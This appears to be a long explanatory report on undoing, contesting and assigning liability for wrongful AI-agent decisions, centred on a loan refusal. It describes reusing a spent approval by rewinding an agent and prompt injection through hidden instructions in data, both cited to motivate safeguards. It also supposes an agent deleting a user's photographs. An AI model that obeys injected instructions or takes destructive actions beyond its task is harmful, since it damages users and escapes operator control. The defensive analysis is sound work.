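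A dishonest employee can use the same feature to reuse an approval. In one example, a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the agent deletes it. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete Bob's data. If the server checks only that the approval is genuine, the deletion goes through. An auditor would notice only by comparing the approvals with the deletions. A server that keeps a record of used approvals can reject the second attempt, and did so in every such test.

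ACRFence, the remedy Zheng and colleagues propose, records every irreversible tool call in an effect log and checks the log before allowing another. After a restore, a language model compares the new call with the log. If the amount and recipient are the same and only details like the reference number differ, ACRFence returns the bank's earlier answer instead of paying again. If the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the payment until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. It also warns an agent that is about to reuse a spent approval.

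Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published the design, and they acknowledge that the model doing the comparison could make mistakes or be deliberately deceived. A later paper, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), sets out formal rules for resuming an agent's work, tests five agent programs against them and supplies a repair.

The lender can avoid the simplest duplicates by having ordinary software create the reference number from the application number, so that the reference stays the same after a restore. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC gave IT Brew similar advice. He recommends leaving critical steps such as database updates to a conventional script, which can also save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps to restore it.

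Even when no payment repeats, a restored agent may make the same mistake again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. A checkpoint from just before the visible failure would therefore often already contain the error. A language model classified the failures, so the exact counts are uncertain.

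### Stopping an action before it takes effect

Nobody can unsend a refusal letter, so the best time to catch a wrongful refusal is before the letter goes out. One way to catch it is to make the agent ask for approval before any action that would be hard to reverse.

Waghmare and Sufi built a gate that does this, along with a register of 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software. They placed 115 of the tools in R4, 21% of the total but 57% of the tools that change anything. These are draft labels for a selection of tools, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions in practice.

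The researchers tested the gate on recordings of 2,158 earlier agent runs. In some runs, attackers had hidden instructions in the data the agent read. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks each to a particular action. The gate would have held all 29 actions for approval, while a simpler rule that requires approval for every change would have held 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, both would have required approval about 1.6 times per run (1,904 times in total for the gate and 1,895 for the simpler rule).

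All 11 extra cases involved visits to web pages. The gate treats these visits as possible leaks if the agent has already read private data, because a web request can carry that data to an outsider. When the researchers treated the visits as ordinary reading, the gate also caught only 18. The experiment supports watching for this kind of leak, but it provides little evidence on whether five classes are better than a distinction between reading and writing. It also doesn't show that anyone would have refused the harmful actions. If staff approve one or two requests for every application, they may stop reading the requests carefully.

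The labels are also open to dispute. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system suggested. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft register, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat this as a measure of accuracy, because Sufi is a co-author and the suggestions influenced him. Many of the differences were about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it. Those facts vary between organisations, so the lender would have to classify its own tools rather than copy a public list.

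POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues developed, looks for a way back before it allows an action. It searches a hand-written list of tools and the actions that reverse them, and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A step with an exact inverse gets the list author's confidence in that inverse, w. A step that the agent can only compensate for gets

φ = w × (1 − loss)

where the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible step gets 0. The weakest step sets the score for the whole sequence, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

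Suppose the lender's list gives the account update a score of 0.95. Refunding a fee has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, so it scores 0.855, and POLAR would allow the two together with that same score. If the loss were 0.2, the refund would score 0.76 and POLAR would block the sequence. Adding the letter reduces the sequence's score to 0 in either case.

Blocking actions also stops useful work. Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service tasks in three industries. POLAR improved the average task-completion score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. With airline bookings, it raised the scores of four models by 0.11 to 0.18 points but lowered those of the two strongest. One model's retail score fell by 0.24. The scores don't measure how much harm was prevented, so a lower score may sometimes be acceptable, but the experiment can't show when.

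Delaying an action interferes less, because the agent can finish its other work while the last step waits. Zhai and colleagues recommend putting irreversible steps as late as possible in a task. The lender's agent could record the refusal, update the account and put the letter in a queue, where staff could still remove it. IT Brew describes a similar arrangement at a cleaning company, where new records go into a temporary store and an employee can undo a mistake before it overwrites a good record.

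The delay makes applicants wait longer for an answer, and it achieves little unless someone looks at the letters in the meantime.

### How long the lender should be able to undo an action

An undo window is the period during which the lender keeps what it needs to reverse an action, such as a saved copy of the account or the right to refund a charge. Its length should depend on how quickly people find errors.

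Suppose people find half of all errors within 10 days, and that an undiscovered error is equally likely to come to light on any day, however old it is. Half of the remaining errors then surface in the next 10 days, half of the rest in the 10 days after that, and so on. The share found within t days is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10)

A 30-day window covers three of these periods, so 87.5% of errors (1 − 1/8) come to light in time. Of 1,000 wrongful refusals, 125 would come to light too late. Catching 95% would take a window of about 43 days, and catching 99% would take about 66. By the same formula, holding a letter for one day catches less than 7% of errors, unless the lender uses that day for an extra check.

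Assuming a constant daily chance of finding each error is optimistic. Routine checks may find some errors within days, while others surface only when an applicant complains. Suppose checks find half of all errors within 10 days, and complaints take 200 days to reveal half of the rest. About half of all errors are still found within 10 days, but a 30-day window now catches only about 55%. The lender should therefore look at how long the slowest errors take to surface, as well as the median.

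A longer window requires the lender to keep more old personal data. It also gives other people more time to change the account or act on the refusal, which makes a clean restoration less likely. Finding errors sooner avoids both problems. If the lender halved the time it takes to find half of all errors, from 10 days to five, the same 30-day window would catch 98.4% of errors under the original assumption.

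## Contesting and correcting a decision

A long undo window helps the loan applicant only if she contests the refusal before the window closes. To do that, she has to learn that an AI agent refused her, understand why and get someone to review the decision. The lender must then correct its records and notify anyone else who relied on them. Each step depends on records that the lender should have kept since the day of the decision.

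| Step | Records needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The letter, its delivery date, and what part any person played in the decision | The letter doesn't mention the agent, so she doesn't know what to ask |
| Explanation | The prompt, credit file and policy the agent received, and its settings | The lender asks the model afterwards and passes on a newly generated reason |
| Human review | The original evidence, anything she has added, and the reviewer's own reasons | The reviewer repeats the agent's verdict or just runs the agent again |
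| Correction | The wrong entry, its source and the corrected version | The lender changes the account but not the data that led to the refusal |
| Repair elsewhere | A list of everyone who received the refusal or the wrong data | A recipient misses the correction, or its next update brings the error back |

### Notice of the refusal

When the lender collects applicants' data, the GDPR requires it to tell them about solely automated decisions with significant effects. This information may be in a privacy notice that the applicant accepted weeks before the refusal. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for it again afterwards, but she has to know about that right to use it.

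In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice, which gives its specific reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) point out in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that these notices may not contain anything she can act on. For example, "credit history too short" may be true, but she can do little to change it soon.

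In Suzuki's tests, the evidence an agent cited varied between runs. A lender that copies such an agent's stated reasons into the notice might blame the applicant's debts in one run and her short employment in the next. She could then spend months paying off a debt that had nothing to do with the refusal.

### What the GDPR gives her

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes without human involvement, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if she explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her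 point of view and contest the decision.

If a credit agency calculates a score and a lender refuses someone because of it, neither company may take responsibility. The agency can say that it didn't refuse anyone, and the lender can say that it didn't calculate the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. The score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*.

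Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a wider package on digital rules. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights network EDRi. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. Soon afterwards, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, so the present wording still applied.

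### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The leading case on explanations began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. The company sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

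An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the enforcement authority decided that the company had already told CK enough. When she challenged this, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

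In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), case C-203/22, the judges held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that telling the person affected how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

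A company that claims trade secrecy must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The judges ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Review by an authority or court also lets outsiders check an explanation against the evidence, because an authority can read a full log that would be useless to the applicant.

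The ruling doesn't discuss systems whose answers vary, but if the agent samples its decision at random, an explanation that leaves this out arguably doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied". The judges' suggestion about different data also becomes harder to apply, because the lender can't truthfully say that €2,000 less debt would have led to approval, only that it would have raised the chance of approval.

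The process can also be slow. In this case, the Court of Justice answered more than five years after CK had won a final decision, and the Vienna court still had to apply the answer. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have expired long before then.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers a gap that the GDPR right leaves when a clerk makes the final decision after reading the agent's recommendation. It applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

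Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. The 2023 consumer credit directive, for instance, gives a right to an explanation of automated credit assessments. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That seems correct for a fully automatic refusal.

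It is unclear whether the applicant can use Article 86 yet. The amended timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* generally applies the Act from 2 August 2026 and does not postpone Article 86. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the rules classifying Annex III systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027. The lender could argue that its agent isn't legally high-risk until then, and the applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment. The lender's argument is probably stronger because Article 86 depends on the classification, so the applicant should rely on the GDPR for now.

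### The cheapest change that would work

An explanation covers why a loan was refused, but the applicant may care more about how to get it next time. Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things she can control. This algorithmic recourse is narrower than having a decision reviewed or remedied, because it takes the model as given and relies on the applicant to change.

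Let x be the facts the model uses about her, a a set of changes to them, and f the model. The cheapest change is the solution to

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

where A(x) is the set of changes that are feasible for her. She can reduce her debt, for example, but not her age. The cost measures how hard a change is. In one version, it is the largest move she must make in any one factor, in percentiles of the population.

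Suppose a lender scores applicants as 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 3, with both amounts in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant earns €30,000 and owes €10,000, so she scores −2. Three changes would each raise her score to 0.

| Change | Move in income | Move in debt | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn €50,000 | 35 percentiles | 0 | 35 |
| Pay off the whole debt | 0 | 50 percentiles | 50 |
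| Earn €40,000 and pay off half the debt | 20 percentiles | 25 percentiles | 25 |

Of these, the combined change is the easiest for the applicant. Ustun and colleagues' software searches all the feasible combinations on a grid of values and can list options for an adverse action notice. For linear models like this one, it can also prove that no feasible change would work. From that proof, a regulator would learn that the applicant has no way to get approved for as long as the lender uses the model.

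Small choices by a model's developers can make a refusal harder or even impossible for an applicant to reverse. Ustun and colleagues trained nine versions of a credit model on data about 30,000 people, varying only a setting that limits how many factors the model uses. The error rate barely changed, but the median change applicants needed to make to be approved almost doubled, from 20 to 39 percentiles, and some people were left with no way to get approved. The cause was a factor recording whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan, since nobody can undo a past default. The researchers suggest replacing it with a factor for recent defaults.

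Another test left people under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult whom this model refused had to move by 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone.

The easiest change isn't always good advice. One list of changes for a 28-year-old included having one more payment 60 to 89 days overdue, because that happened to improve the applicant's score under the model's formula. The lists also leave out factors that the applicant might change by accident while following them. The proof that no change would reverse the decision works only for linear models, so a lender can't obtain it for an agent that runs on a language model.

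### Advice when the answer varies

Ustun and colleagues assume that the model gives the same answer every time. If it doesn't, the lender has to choose how reliable the advice should be. The problem becomes

minimise cost(a; x), subject to Pr[F(x + a) = approve] ≥ r and a ∈ A(x)

where F is the varying system and r is the lowest acceptable chance of approval in a single run.

Suppose the agent currently approves the applicant in 60% of runs. Repaying €1,000 of debt would raise this to 80%, €2,000 to 93% and €3,000 to 97%. If r, the minimum approval rate that the lender's advice must achieve, is 95%, the lender should advise her to repay €3,000. If r is 90%, €2,000 is enough. If r is 50%, she needn't change anything, even though the agent has just refused her.

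She could also apply again. If the runs are independent, she has a 93.6% chance (1 − 0.4³) of at least one success in three attempts, about the same as if she repaid €2,000 and applied once. This favours people who know that the agent's answers vary and have time to keep trying. If the lender blocks repeat applications, the chance result of the first run stands.

The lender has to estimate these probabilities from repeated runs. By the rule for clean runs, 59 approvals out of 59 would support a claim that a change leads to approval at least 95% of the time. But a change that works 97% of the time would pass that test only about one time in six, so the lender needs a longer test that tolerates a few refusals. If the lender tries many possible changes and picks the one with the best results, those results will be partly due to luck, so it should test that change again with fresh runs before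 recommending it to the applicant.

### Advice after a model update

While the applicant saves €3,000, the lender may change the prompt or the provider may update the model. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such a change, and that under the new version her repayment would lead to approval only 70% of the time. Her overall chance falls from 97% to about 89% (0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.70). This can happen even if the new model is no worse, since Ustun and colleagues' credit models had similar error rates but required very different changes of applicants.

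The lender could recommend a larger repayment as a safety margin, but it can't calculate the right margin for a model that doesn't exist yet. Keeping the old version for returning applicants would work if the lender ran the model itself, but a customer of a hosted service usually can't keep an old version.

A better solution is for the lender to promise approval if she makes the stated change by a certain date and nothing else in her finances gets worse. The lender can keep this promise whatever the model's output. The lender takes on some risk, because a refusal by the new version may be justified, so it would want a short deadline. To honour the promise, it must record the advice, the date and the facts the advice was based on. If the lender makes no promise, its letter should at least state that the advice may expire.

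### Is a varying decision arbitrary?

If each run approves the applicant with probability 0.6, two independent runs disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so it would not be unusual for the clerk's rerun to contradict the original decision.

Researchers have studied a similar problem, called predictive multiplicity, in which several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. A developer who picks one of these models decides those people's cases without a reason specific to them. But the developer chooses only once, and the chosen model then treats everyone consistently, whereas the lender's agent makes a new random choice on every run.

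The refusal is arguably arbitrary because no fact about the applicant distinguishes the run that refused her from one that would have approved her. Any reason given in the letter was equally true in both runs. She can dispute a claim that her debts are too high, but not the random number that led to the different outcomes.

Defenders of such a system could say that every cut-off separates people who are almost identical, and that lotteries can be fair. They could add that if every lender used the same model and it always gave the same answer, someone it misjudged could never borrow anywhere, whereas some randomness would give her another chance.

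These are good arguments for an open lottery, with published odds and a recorded draw, among applicants the lender considers equally eligible, but they don't justify a hidden draw followed by a letter that gives reasons. A published cut-off also differs from a hidden draw, because the applicant can check which side of it she is on and argue that it is in the wrong place.

In 2017, a US court considered a challenge by Houston teachers to an algorithm that their school district used to identify teachers to dismiss. According to the research institute Chatham House, the court found that the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure their scores were correct, or to verify or replicate them independently. The district later settled the case and abandoned the system. The ruling rested on constitutional rights against public authorities, so it doesn't bind a private lender. But a borrower assessed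 by an AI agent whose output varies between runs has the same difficulty, and only a record of the original run can make up for it.

### Averaging, abstaining and referral

The lender could run the agent several times and take the majority answer. With five runs, the applicant's chance of approval rises only from 60% to 68%, and two separate sets of five runs would still give different majority answers 43% of the time. With 101 runs, her chance would be about 98%. Someone whom the agent approves in 40% of runs would have only about a 2% chance, and someone it approves in exactly 50% would still have a 50% chance.

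Taking the majority result of several runs makes a decision more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the agent misreads a foreign payslip in 60% of runs, taking the majority of five raises the error rate to 68%.

The lender could instead issue an automatic decision only when all five runs agree, and abstain otherwise. It would then abstain on this applicant 91% of the time, but it would also abstain on some clear cases. Suppose one applicant in ten is like her and the agent gives each of the other nine the same answer in 98% of runs. The lender would abstain on about 18% of applications, and almost half of those would be clear cases. Allowing one dissenting run would reduce the workload, but more borderline cases would be decided automatically.

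If the agent abstains, someone still has to make the decision. When the case goes to a person, the applicant can give her side and the reviewer can phone the credit agency. But two reviewers may also disagree, and a hurried one may follow the agent. Abstention with referral to a person is still the best of these options for refusals, provided the lender has enough staff to examine the cases properly. Averaging is more useful for identifying borderline cases than for deciding them.

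### When a person reviews the refusal

Seeing the agent's decision first may influence a reviewer, as an AI system's suggested tool ratings influenced Sufi. The lender can reduce this effect by asking the reviewer to decide from the evidence before seeing the agent's decision. The reviewer also needs the authority to approve the loan, because otherwise the applicant's right to contest the refusal achieves little.

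Overturn rates, the share of reviews that change the decision, are easy to misread. A review that only reran the agent would reverse this applicant's refusal 60% of the time without anyone finding a mistake. A high rate may therefore reflect chance, and a low one may mean that reviewers defer to the agent. The lender should record what the reviewer found as well as the result.

The number of appeals matters too. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people, 200 appeal, and reviewers overturn 80 of those refusals. We can't infer much from this 40% overturn rate about the 9,800 people who didn't appeal, because those who appeal may have stronger cases, or may just be more confident or have more free time.

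To estimate how many uncontested refusals were wrong, an auditor could draw 300 of them at random and have people review them without seeing the agent's verdict. If the reviewers would have approved 15 (5%), the best estimate is that 490 of all the uncontested refusals were wrong, with a plausible range of about 300 to 800. This is several times the number found through appeals.

### Correcting the file and its copies

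Suppose the reviewer finds that the credit file contained another customer's debts. The applicant can check her data under her right of access and have errors corrected under Article 16 of the GDPR. Correcting the file doesn't change the refusal, so the lender must also decide again. If it only reruns the agent on the corrected file, the agent may refuse her by chance. The reviewer should make the new decision, and the lender should mark the old one as withdrawn rather than delete it, so that the audit trail stays intact.

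The error may have come from the credit agency or from a company that supplies its data. If the lender corrects only its own copy, the wrong debts will return with the next application. They can also return if the agency corrects its file but its supplier sends the old data again next month. Each correction therefore has to reach the source of the error as well as everyone who received it.

Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also tell the applicant who those recipients are if she asks. The lender can do this only if it recorded each disclosure at the time. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that refuses an applicant based on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it. She can then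 dispute the entry with the agency directly.

Other lenders may have refused her in the meantime because of the same debts. A correction sent to them doesn't oblige them to reopen those decisions, so she may have to apply to each one again. She would have to go to court to claim any money she lost through the delay.

Correcting one person's file isn't enough when the method behind the decision is at fault. According to Chatham House, a Finnish tribunal found in 2018 that a credit company had discriminated against an applicant. The company had judged him by statistics about other people, using criteria such as gender, first language, age and residential area, instead of his own credit history. The tribunal prohibited the company from using the method. Chatham House argues that complaint systems built around individuals deal better with serious harm to a few people than with harm to many, and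 recommends allowing groups and representatives to challenge a whole system.

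## Liability and damages

Correcting the file and deciding again may get the applicant her loan, but it won't return the money she lost while she waited. Suppose she had paid a €5,000 deposit on a house, and the seller kept it because the wrongful refusal meant she couldn't complete the purchase. She can recover the €5,000 as damages (money paid to compensate for a harm) only if someone else is legally liable for her loss.

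### Negligence and product liability

In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reported from a discussion in Washington that a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and a legally recognised injury caused by that failure. The applicant could argue that the lender had a duty to check whose debts it was looking at, that it failed to compare the dates of birth, and that this failure led to the refusal.

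In a product liability claim, she would have to show that the agent was a defective product, or came without adequate warnings, and that this caused her damage. Where product liability is strict, as it is in the EU, she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

Varying outputs make both claims harder to prove. If an agent makes a harmful error once in 1,000 runs, an expert who runs it 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The defendant can then show the court 100 clean runs, although these are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% by the earlier rule for clean runs.

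Even if a record of the original run proves the error, the defendant may argue that every system sometimes errs and that one error in 1,000 is unavoidable. In a negligence case, the strength of this defence depends on the precautions that were available. Comparing two dates of birth costs almost nothing, so a low error rate is a poor excuse for not doing it. The defence is stronger when no affordable check would have caught the error.

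Causation is even harder to prove. In the earlier replay example, the agents refused the loan in 90 of 100 runs with the mistaken debt objection and in 40 of 100 without it. If the mistake never helps an applicant, 40 of the 90 refusals would have happened anyway, and the mistake caused the other 50, or 56% of the refusals. A court that asks whether the mistake more probably than not caused the refusal would narrowly find for the applicant. If the agents had refused her in 50 of the runs without the mistake, the figure would be 44% and she would lose. With only 100 runs in each condition, the margin of error around 56% runs from about 43% to 65%, so the experiment might not settle the case.

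Some legal systems award damages for a lost chance in certain cases, which avoids this all-or-nothing result. The mistake cut her chance of approval from 60% to 10%, so she might recover half the deposit, or €2,500.

Her loss is also purely financial, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for such losses, however strong the evidence. In the EU, her best route is probably Article 82 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to damages for harm caused by a breach of the regulation. She could argue that the lender processed inaccurate data about her or denied her the human review she was entitled to.

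### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. It treats software as a product, even when it runs on someone else's servers, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business.

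The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give the original wording, "after 9 December", which left products launched on the 9th under neither directive. A correction published in May 2026 closed this gap. An agent that a lender launched in October falls under the old rules, but a later update that substantially modifies the agent can bring it under the new ones.

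The applicant would not recover her deposit under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Its preamble excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination as grounds for liability on their own. Only natural persons can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI after the July attack.

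The directive could help her if the agent caused a different kind of harm. Suppose the lender puts the agent in a phone app, and it deletes her family photographs while collecting her payslips. If she pays €400 to recover the photographs, the directive covers that loss. She would have no such loss if she could restore them for free from a backup.

The lender would count as the manufacturer if it developed the app or put its own name on it. The model's supplier could also be liable if its component made the app defective. If both were liable, she could claim the whole €400 from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

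A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings can't make a defective product safe, so a notice that "outputs may vary" would not protect the lender. This leaves less room to argue that rare failures are unavoidable, though a court must still decide how much safety the public can expect from an agent.

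The preamble would also let a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If that rule extends to software, a claimant could rely on a defect someone else has proven in the same model version, even if the output that harmed the claimant never recurs. No court has had the chance to apply the new directive to this question.

Manufacturers can still avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company can't excuse missing a defect because its own tests were short. Manufacturers can also argue that the defect arose after the product went on sale, but this defence no longer covers faulty updates within their control. A provider that silently changes a model can't escape liability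 by arguing that the original version was safe.

### Disclosure and missing logs

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. This can include documents the defendant must compile specially, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. The court can also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who reads a document.

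The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But the court presumes part of this in the following situations, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

| What the court finds | What it presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The lender withholds the agent's log |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | Defect | The app lacks a logging function that the law requires |
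| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | An agent sent to read payslips deletes photographs |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Causal link | Other users lost files through the same fault |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is likely and too difficult to prove | Experts can't reproduce the deletion, but other evidence points to a fault |

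The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Nobody expects the claimant to reproduce the explosion. The same reasoning suits an agent whose harmful action was obvious but doesn't recur, though the claimant would still need a record of the deletion.

The rule in the last row of the table helps claimants when the malfunction is less obvious. Under the preamble, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works or why that makes causation hard to establish. She must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, which is a lower standard than the high degree of probability that national law often demands.

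A missing log can count against the lender in more than one way. The preamble expressly lists products that can't log their operation as the law requires among those courts should presume defective. The AI Act's logging duty for credit scoring doesn't start until December 2027, so it can't support this presumption before then. The lender could also argue that the logging rule was not meant to prevent the damage in question.

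The court presumes a defect if the lender has the log and withholds it. It is less clear what happens if the lender deleted the log before the claim, because the disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The claimant would then have to rely on another presumption. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so a lender that deletes its logs after six months may lose the evidence it needs to rebut her claim.

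### Which countries have adopted the directive

The directive gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. In June, only Hungary had adopted its law and ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, listed Croatia as having adopted its law too. It listed 12 more countries as having started and 13, including France and Spain, as having reported no significant progress.

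That count did not include Germany's new law, published on 27 October, so at least three countries had finished. Ireland had not yet published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant normally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

The national versions also differ. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which makes the presumption easier to obtain. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that Germany extended disclosure to third parties. A claimant who has sued only the lender could therefore ask the court to order the model provider to produce its records. The provider may withhold trade secrets, and its refusal doesn't create a presumption against the lender. If the parties disagree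 over secrecy, a court-appointed expert can examine material such as source code or training data before the other side sees it.

At a parliamentary hearing in April, Felix Methmann of the consumer federation called for a right to disclosure before people sue. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for one because he expected companies to reveal helpful evidence voluntarily to discourage hopeless lawsuits, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). A lender may do this if its log supports its defence, but a lender with a damaging log has a strong incentive to wait for a court order. The applicant must then decide whether to risk the cost of suing without having seen the log.

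In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October on treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) expects the Commission's final report in late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

### What courts have decided so far

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on a chatbot's mistakes. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The customer had kept a screenshot of the answer, so the chatbot did not have to reproduce it.

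The case matters to the loan applicant because the customer recovered a purely financial loss. But he had relied on a false statement, while her complaint is about a wrong decision. The ruling also comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts. In *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the law firm Dickinson Wright predicts that American courts will reach the same result, but this isn't settled law.

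In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversation with an AI companion. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. According to an opinion article in the Observer, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the content it produced. She also held that the defendants owed users a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk and could reduce it.

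The alleged design defects included having no age check and no way to report problems. Such features are the same in every conversation, so a claimant can prove them without reproducing any particular output. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for people harmed by non-deterministic systems. But the judge decided only that the claims could go forward, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so the case set no binding precedent.

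In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells AI hiring software, could be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent, meaning it acted on their behalf. The court has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated. A similar argument might let a borrower who was refused a loan sue the company that supplied the lender's software.

Claims about AI agents that act on their own are at an earlier stage. Dickinson Wright reports that by November 2026 a non-profit group had sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws, and Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. OpenAI is contesting the non-profit's suit, and points out that it published a technical report and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards. Until courts rule, these suits show only what claimants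 believe the law covers.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

American hacking law generally requires intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to address this. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes damage or loss.

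The bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards into an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop violations. The bill was still a proposal in November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI.

The bill's use of "recklessly" matters because a program has no state of mind for a court to examine. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley described users who deploy an agent recklessly, and a court could apply that test to a person or company. The standard for developers looks closer to negligence, since it includes risks they merely had reason to know about.

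The bill would not help the loan applicant even if Congress passed it, because it covers only hacking. An earlier bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin is more relevant to other harms. It would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims against their makers, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

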